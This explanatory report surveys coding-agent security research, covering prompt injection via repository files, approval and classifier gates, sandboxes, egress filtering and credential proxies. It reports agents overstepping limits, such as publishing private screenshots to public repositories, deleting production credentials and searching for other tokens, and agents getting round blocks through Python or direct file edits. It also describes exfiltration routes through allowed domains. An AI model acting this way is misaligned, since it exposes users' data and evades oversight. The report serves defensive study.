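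AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate, so it isn't clear how often an agent would refuse. Its conclusions also go further than the test. It advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It considers sandboxes insufficient, citing two earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but didn't try to escape from one. The hostile program could have looked for the keys in the home folder on a developer's laptop, but would have found little worth stealing on a disposable machine that held only the copy of geopy.

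### Outside files in a private repository

A private repository can carry these risks too. Only authorised people and programs can change it, but they add many files that they didn't write.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the developer's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings as trusted. It treats everything from the repository, including AGENTS.md, and all command output as untrusted, even if the repository belongs to the user.

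A developer might copy the currency library into the payments repository to correct its rounding. If the library's folder includes a CLAUDE.md, Claude Code loads that file when the agent opens the rounding code, so the company's agent receives instructions from the library's author. The author may have meant them only for people working on the library, but they could still conflict with the company's own instructions.

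A contractor's branch can contain settings and hooks as well as code. A colleague who checks out the branch to review it gets these files in a folder they may have trusted months ago. Before Google fixed Gemini CLI, a contractor who was allowed to propose changes, but not to see the review pipeline's credentials, could have read those credentials by adding an environment file to the branch.

Files left by earlier agent runs can also steer an agent or run code. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises developers to treat files that a sandboxed agent has changed like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, because the agent can alter Git hooks, pipeline configuration or editor tasks that may later run outside the sandbox. In the Codex attack that Novee presented, one agent left an AGENTS.md file for the next. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, OpenAI has since documented that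 file as an untrusted input. Novee's researchers warned that other companies whose workflows pass files between agents may still be vulnerable.

Bouras and colleagues also measured how often text from a repository leads to a harmful action. They placed instructions in a README, an AGENTS.md, a skill, a source file and the output of a command. They tested each location with five Python repair tasks, three times per task, for a total of 75 runs per setup. In the three comparison setups, which gave agents either broad permissions or one policy for the whole task, agents took the harmful action in 33 to 47 of the 75 runs.

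The paper's own system, CapScope, first uses a model to predict which files and commands the task will need. The model receives only the developer's request and the file names, so text planted inside a file can't influence the prediction. The harness turns the prediction into fixed permissions before any agent reads the repository, and gives each agent only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code. With CapScope, the harmful action took place in 3 of the 75 runs. CapScope completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 in the other setups.

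CapScope doesn't control what an allowed command does once it starts. Running a Python test also runs the project code that the test imports. At the payments company, the refund test runs the currency library with the same access as the test. A malicious update to the library could therefore read the card processor's key, even if the agent ignored every planted instruction.

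## Approving actions, and the harm agents do without an attacker

A coding agent can do damage even when no attacker has planted malicious instructions for it to read. It may take a step the developer never asked for because that step helps finish the task. Approval is supposed to stop such steps, so its value depends on how often the rule, person or classifier reviewing the agent's actions catches them.

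### Screenshots in public repositories

Suppose a developer at the payments company asks the agent to fix the layout of the refund screen and show reviewers before-and-after screenshots. Until September 2026, GitHub's image upload for pull requests worked only in a browser, so agents, which work from the command line, couldn't use it. According to *PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, many agents instead created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

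Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed in more than 900 repositories. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent published screenshots showing a utility company's billing records, and the screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. In 93% of cases, the exposed images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that audited only its own GitHub organisation would have missed them. Most secret scanners would also have missed them because they read text, not images.

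The practice spread partly through a small open-source tool called gitshot, which publishes screenshots for code reviews. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, and at several large ones the agent had found it by itself. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features weeks or months from release.

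Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The developer asked for a new header colour and wanted to see the result. The agent worked out that GitHub wouldn't display images from a private repository in a pull request, so it created a public repository for the two screenshots. In its explanation, it mentioned that the project was private, but only as a technical obstacle. Glow doesn't say which permission mode it used, so the test doesn't show whether a person or a classifier had a chance to refuse the action.

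On 1 September, GitHub removed the immediate cause by adding an option for attaching images to its command-line tool, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026). The article adds that Glow hasn't explained how it found and counted the images or said whether outsiders took any. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* quotes Glow's broader advice that security teams should configure agents not to work unattended, but this would help only if the person supervising reads what the agent proposes.

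### Doing more than the task required

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents: agents deleted remote Git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve.

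Other cases adapted from the log follow the same pattern. One agent hit a login error and searched environment variables and configuration files for another token. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A third retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. If the payments agent's test key expired, a similar search for another token could lead it to the credentials for the live payment system.

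*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep when given harmless requests, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agents with the approval step disabled. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything. A benchmark that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted this as a success.

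Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask whether to continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness, so choosing a careful model isn't enough.

In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. They warn benchmark designers that a test that states the limits no longer measures whether an agent can infer them. For a company, stating the limits is also an easy precaution, though it covers only those somebody thinks to write down. Few developers asking for a screenshot would have thought to forbid public repositories.

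### Stored rules and human reviewers

Claude Code and Codex both combine stored rules, human approval and a classifier. A stored rule to allow, deny or ask about an action gives the same result however persuasive the agent is, but it usually works by matching text. Anthropic warns that a rule to ask before any command beginning with "git push" misses a push with an option between those two words.

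Rules that allow actions are often broader than they look. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same thing because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether. (Rules that users saved by choosing "don't ask again" also stored passwords in some of the leaked settings files.)

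People can also use rules to postpone a decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

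The group that wrote rules stopped the fewest excessive actions, with a block rate 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved each action and 14.5 points below that of the group with automated review. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they usually said yes when asked. They approved by hand 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. Developers might write better rules for shell commands than these participants did for emails and payments, but an "ask" rule still leaves the decision to a person.

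That person may not be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the review process contributed to 105 of them. In 80, an action ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

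Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can't make up for this, because the change under review may contain no trace of what the agent did while making it, and the code itself may be good, as it could have been in the PixelLeak pull requests.

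The survey covered seven types of action. Respondents were least likely to skip close review when letting an agent read secrets or other sensitive files, but 21% still often did so. For access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, the figure was 36%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact shares may not apply to other developers, but they give little support to the idea that awareness training would fix the problem.

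Some harnesses learn from past approvals, which is risky if people gave them without much thought. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve actions because they are tired. They also recommend that prompts let people refuse one action without refusing the whole approach. A developer who refuses to let the agent upload a screenshot to one site might mean "use another site" or "don't publish this anywhere", and the agent has to guess which if the prompt records only a refusal.

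### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. It started as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the original design, Anthropic handled each proposed action as follows:

1. Claude Code applies the user's stored rules. It first sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Narrow rules stay in force, and the actions they allow never reach the classifier.
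2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A model, originally Sonnet 4.6, gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it. The action runs unless this second check also blocks it.
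5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In an unattended run it originally ended the process.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send the agent's environment variables to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the upload. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

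This design sometimes withholds information the classifier needs. Suppose a developer tells the payments agent to delete its old test database. The agent lists the databases and picks one. The classifier gets the name in the delete command but not the list, so it can't check whether the database belongs to that developer or to a colleague.

The classifier also decides what the user authorised. By default, anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. More than 20 rules describe what to block, including sending internal data outside, disabling logs, searching for usable credentials and pushing directly to a project's main branch.

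The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, whereas the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history.

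Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

### Testing people against the classifier

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it argued that the mode should be compared with how people actually respond to permission prompts. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention when asked about the overall approach.

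A controlled study provides more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped six, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

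The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Willison agreed that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no real consequences. A developer at the payments company might look harder at a command that could delete the customer database, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for people working on their own systems. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone, and it fits what developers say about their own habits in the survey by Wu and colleagues, so the study still supports the claim that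 attention fades.

The comparison is less informative about the classifier in everyday use. Anthropic designed it and used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the misses Anthropic had found earlier mostly involved the question of whether the user had consented. The result also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was graded 7 or above, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among those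 in auto mode, 2.4% did.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in each mode. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions, the pipeline might flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. The share would then be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though serious harm occurred in more auto mode sessions. Anthropic gives no flagging rates that would rule this out. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have used it for different work.

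The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, and auto mode may well be safer than the manual approval it replaced. But the size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because Anthropic selected the sessions, graded them with a model and had a commercial interest in the result.

### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test from April 2026 produced much worse figures for the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts that are clear about the goal but often vague about its limits. The tasks are to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many items they could cover and how much is at stake. For each one, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

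Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside those limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Part of this comes from the exemption for file edits. The simulated systems stored their state in files inside the project folder, so when the agent couldn't find the usual command to cancel a job, it sometimes edited the list of jobs directly. Auto mode could block the command to cancel a colleague's job, but an edit that removed the same job from the list never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits, and 51 of those edits were unsafe.

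Real computing clusters don't usually let anyone cancel a job by editing a file in a repository, so the overall miss rate probably overstates the danger for many companies. The rate is more realistic where project files control live systems, for example when a company keeps its server configuration in the repository and applies changes automatically.

Even with edits excluded, the classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed. Auto mode raised the number of tasks the agent completed safely from 38 to 42, out of 128.

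| Test of auto mode | Source | Unsafe actions | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from employees' sessions | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81.0% |

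Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tests contain different kinds of action. Anthropic collected cases where an agent overstepped in ordinary work and somebody noticed. AmPermBench is designed with similarly named permitted and forbidden items side by side, and it counts every wrong choice. A command that deletes a colleague's branch looks almost the same as one that deletes the user's own.

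To tell them apart, the classifier would need information about who owns each branch, which is often in the tool results that Claude Code leaves out of the classifier's input. Leaving those results out protects the classifier from planted instructions but makes this kind of mistake harder to catch. The classifier's miss rate was 77.6% when a request could cover many items, compared with 94.4% when the request named a single item. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorised each target, though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

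The study used one model, four kinds of artificial task and one run per prompt. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The study's miss rates apply when someone gives a loosely worded instruction about a system that several people share. This happens in normal work, but the rates shouldn't be read as an estimate for normal work as a whole.

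### What has changed since

Anthropic has revised auto mode several times since that test. As of November 2026, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, and the default classifier is the newer Sonnet 5, although Anthropic's servers now do the review in many sessions (Anthropic).

Some of the changes address the misses involving consent. A user who wants to lift a block now has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't name the branch. The classifier also receives information about whether there is uncommitted work before a command that could discard it. It never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally (Anthropic).

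The list of blocked actions now covers something close to PixelLeak. Auto mode is supposed to keep private repository content out of any public place, and to check whether the destination of a push or pull request is public. Anthropic reports a similar case among its own staff. When an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it.

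Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set Anthropic never saw. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is better evidence of improvement than a retest on the shared attacks alone, though it covers only attacks, not ambiguous requests.

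File edits in the working folder still skip the classifier unless they affect certain protected paths, so most of the unsafe edits in AmPermBench would probably still go through. Anthropic has added a later check for one serious case, in which the agent changes a build pipeline so that it would send a secret somewhere new. The classifier is supposed to block the commit or push.

Two other changes could weaken the protection. First, the classifier now reads the project's CLAUDE.md, so a company can write "never force-push" once for both the agent and the classifier. But that file can come from an outsider, and the original design kept text from files away from the classifier to prevent manipulation. Second, Claude Code no longer ends an unattended run when it reaches the limit on blocked actions. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent can keep trying other approaches.

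Users can set limits in conversation, such as telling Claude not to push until they have reviewed the change. The classifier applies these limits, but Claude Code doesn't store them as rules, so they can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action. Commands allowed by a narrow rule still bypass the classifier, even if the agent adds a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. A setting called classifyAllShell sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay (Anthropic).

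Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode for production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Similarly, the payments company could let the classifier handle the refund tests and require a person's approval for anything that touches the live payment system. The developer would then see few enough prompts to read each one, but could still approve a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. A deny rule, or a session without the live credentials, would protect the payment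 system even when the developer isn't paying attention.

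## Limiting files, network and credentials: what each restriction gains and costs

A limit that the harness or the operating system enforces works the same way on the hundredth command as on the first, because it only checks whether an action falls within preset bounds. But if those bounds are too wide, an attacker still has a route out, and if they are too narrow, the agent can't complete its task.

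### What the products offer

HarnessSecurity-Bench (Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) examined 40 harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, and sorted their security features into ten mechanisms. Two researchers and three language models independently rated whether each harness had each mechanism. Of the 400 combinations, 205 were confirmed as present and 83 as missing. The other 112 were unclear, which was the result for 53% of the closed-source ratings and 16% of the open-source ones. A company that buys a closed-source product often can't tell from the documentation which protections the product has.

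Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53%) are off until a user turns them on. That count includes auto-approve, one of the ten types, which removes confirmation prompts and is therefore safer left off. Excluding auto-approve, 83 of the 175 protective mechanisms (47%) are opt-in. Read-only modes are nearly always opt-in (30 of 31), whereas MCP permissions (22 of 29) and audit logs (20 of 22) are usually on by default.

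Teams rarely seem to write limits into the agent files they share. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found declared permissions in under 1% of public agent configuration files, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. However, Madatha describes the program that detected them as fragile.

### Files, commands and tools

A path limit lists the folders an agent can read or change. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, a company can block the home folder to hide the server keys, then allow the project folder inside it so the agent can still see the code. This works because the rule with the narrower path takes precedence.

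Some files inside the project need protection too. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings, Git hooks and shell startup files. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could add a hook that the harness would later run with the developer's full access.

Exceptions can undo a path limit. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database drivers, because they don't use the proxy that carries the sandbox's network traffic. A developer can exclude these commands from the sandbox, but they then run with no file or network limits. If an excluded command is a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it. The agent can also propose to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. A stored rule that allows the command also allows the retry, unless the company has turned retries off.

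Read-only mode prevents lasting changes. It suits questions and code review, but the agent can still read any key within reach.

A command allowlist permits the commands it names and blocks or requires approval for the rest. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials with Qwen Code, planted instructions described running an unauthorised checking program as a required step. The allowlist blocked the program, but after finishing its legitimate work, the agent ran it through Python, which was on the list. In another trial, the agent completed the task without running the program, so the task did not require it.

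A denylist blocks the commands it names and permits the rest, so it helps only when an attack uses one of those commands. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, where the attacks involved deleting database tables and copying a signing key, turning on a denylist cut attack success from 41.7% to 1.3%. In a test by Bouras and colleagues, a fixed list of familiar dangers made almost no difference, and agents took the harmful action in 46 of 75 runs with the list and 47 without it. The planted instructions in that test asked for ordinary steps, such as editing a project file, which the list didn't cover. Even in HarnessSecurity-Bench, the list built into the open-source agent gptme, which users can't switch off, let 40% of the attack effects through.

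MCP permissions control which servers an agent can use and which of their tools it can call. They help when an attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, some of the tools agents kept could still change protected data. This is a reason for the payments company to give its agent a tracker connection that can read issues but not edit them.

### How data leaves through an allowed domain

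Egress is the network traffic leaving the agent's environment. A company can block all of it or allow only certain destinations, usually identified by domain name because the IP addresses of outside services change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, gives an example in which the agent can reach only the DNS service, the gateway to its tools and one model.

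Most companies need a longer list, and some of the names on it may cover storage that strangers can rent. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the company's cloud agents upload screenshots, videos and logs to one bucket, a named storage area in Amazon's cloud. For the uploads to work, a customer who restricts egress has to add the bucket's address, which combines its name with an ending that all buckets in the region share. Cursor warns against replacing the name with a wildcard, because that would open all of those buckets.

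One of those buckets could belong to an attacker. If the payments company used the wildcard, a hijacked agent could copy the old transactions to that bucket, and a log that recorded only domains would show traffic to Amazon, as it would for a normal upload.

The same problem affects any site where outsiders can have accounts. Anthropic says GitHub's main domain could let data out. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* reports that "Common dependencies", OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex's cloud, also contains several ways for data to leave.

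Other leaks come from how the filter works:

- A rule that permits only requests for fetching data may not limit where they go. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) documents a case in which such a rule, combined with an allowlist, failed because some allowed sites fetched other addresses for the agents.
- Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that a program supplies and doesn't normally decrypt the connection. A program may therefore be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting (Anthropic). A company can substitute its own proxy that inspects the traffic, but Claude Code's domain lists then no longer apply to that traffic.
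- An allowed name can point to an internal address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that resolve only to local addresses, including the address from which cloud machines obtain information about themselves and often temporary credentials.

A short list of exact names reduces all of these risks. But as Anthropic acknowledges, a setup that allows any outbound traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

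### What happens when the restrictions are on

The second part of HarnessSecurity-Bench measures nine of the ten mechanisms, leaving out audit logs because they only record what happened. Zhu and colleagues built 23 coding tasks and planted misleading material in places such as documentation, tool descriptions and web services. The developer's own request was never misleading, and the agent could always complete it without causing harm.

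The experiment consisted of 2,500 trials on six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code), all with the model GLM-5.2. Each trial ran in a fresh container. After the agent stopped, fixed programs checked separate parts of the requested work and separate effects of the attack, such as whether a protected file had changed. Utility is the share of the work checks that passed, and attack success is the share of the checked attack effects that occurred.

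| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
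| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

With auto-approve off, a second model reviewed each request, so the first row doesn't measure human approval. The reviewer's effect varied greatly between harnesses. In Codex, 81.7% of the attack checks still passed. In Qwen Code, none passed, but the agent completed only half of the legitimate work.

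Network isolation lowered utility by 24.5 points. Of the 162 work checks lost, 161 involved a required network interaction. In one task, the agent had to install a library from a package registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Claude Code's isolation blocked both the installation and the data transfer. A list that permitted only the registry would probably have allowed the installation and still blocked the transfer, as long as the attacker's server was somewhere else.

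On the read-only tasks, the restriction reduced utility for little security benefit, because attacks rarely succeeded without it and most of the lost checks required a lasting change. This result is more relevant to using the mode for repairs than for review. The denylist raised utility partly because some reports were acceptable only if they omitted the signing key, which the attack would have copied into them.

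The effect of path restriction varied widely between harnesses, so averages are misleading. It cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed it in Qwen Code. This may be because the attacks worked through helper programs, which a rule on the harness's own file tools doesn't stop unless the operating system also enforces it. The loss of utility under project trust came entirely from Gemini CLI, which wouldn't start in an untrusted folder. In the other four harnesses, project trust lowered attack success from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate work.

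These results are good evidence that a setting can fail in one product and work in another, but they are much weaker as estimates of risk. A different model might ignore more or fewer of the planted instructions. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the attacks themselves, with two to four tasks for each mechanism, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. For example, network isolation isn't necessarily better than a command allowlist, because the two faced different attacks.

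Counting checks instead of trials also affects the attack success rate. One of the two auto-approve tasks has five attack checks and the other has one, so the first task determines five-sixths of the rate. If an agent in that task leaked a build token but did nothing else harmful, the trial would count as 20% attack success, although one token may be all an attacker wants.

### The cost when nobody attacks

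Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions hinder agents in normal work. They ran 12 models, each in a coding harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench under three policies. The first had no restrictions. The second removed the agent's administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only, removed ways to regain privileges, and limited outbound network access to 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, plus the harness vendor's address.

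Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost, so a company's choice of model could depend on which matters more to it.

Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, average success was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% with all restrictions in place. Most of the drop therefore appeared before the network and file limits were added.

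Agents seldom gave up when something blocked them. Instead, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, often after building a workaround. In 200 restricted runs that the researchers read closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds such as compiling a set of tools from source because the usual download was blocked. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so they learned of them only through errors. Describing the limits in the project's instructions might save some of this effort, though the study didn't test that.

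The losses were also predictable from whether a task's published solution still worked under the strictest policy. Where it did, the success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%), but where it broke and another solution was possible, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, a company can replay a few old bug fixes, such as the earlier refund fixes, under the planned restrictions. If they no longer install or pass their tests, the agent will probably struggle too.

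### Using a credential without holding it

Blocking the file that contains the card processor's key protects the key but breaks the refund test. As in Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy can add the key to requests instead, which Anthropic suggests for high-security setups. On a developer's machine, Claude Code's sandbox can do this through a process called masking:

1. The developer registers the key and the hosts it belongs to.
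2. The refund test receives a placeholder where it would normally find the key.
3. The test sends a request containing the placeholder, and the proxy decrypts the request and checks the host.
4. If the host is on the key's list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

A malicious library that copies the placeholder gets a string that is useless anywhere else. Code that refuses to start without a key still works, because it can send the placeholder.

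If the developer lists no hosts for a key, Claude Code's proxy adds the key to requests for every allowed domain. The developer can supply a pattern to find a key in a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, the agent's commands can read the real file by default. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks files containing keys instead of masking them, so programs that need those files fail (Anthropic). Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy for Docker's sandboxes, with an option that weakens the protection by passing real login tokens into the sandbox.

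Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested this kind of arrangement in a product from their own company, Corvic. A program in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers couldn't find the token in the sandbox's environment variables or the usual credential files. They also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of them received the token. All 16 checks passed. In a separate case, the vault put a key in the wrong part of a request, and the request failed without exposing the key. This small vendor test didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination, so it shows that the basic design works but not how well it would resist a determined attacker.

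Some services accept short-lived tokens, so the agent needs no stored key. A Cursor cloud agent, for example, can request a signed statement of its identity and present it to Amazon's or Google's cloud, which checks the signature. A stolen token soon expires, but a hijacked agent can keep requesting and misusing new ones for as long as it runs.

A token can also grant only part of the access it derives from. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. Each token can only reduce the permissions of the previous one, and only the agent that received it can use it. In the paper's own test scenarios, the broker blocked four kinds of attack, including token theft, that succeeded in an ordinary setup.

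For a coding agent, the most useful limit is usually one token per repository. If the service can't issue such a token, a proxy can impose a similar limit. fnox's *Credential proxy*, the manual for an open-source tool, has an example that permits a GitHub token only on GitHub's API, for certain types of request and under one path. The path contains an owner's name but no repository name, so it covers all of that owner's repositories. The payments company would have to add a repository's name to limit access to one of its 40 repositories. The tool also doesn't stop an agent that runs under the developer's account from reaching the original secret in other ways.

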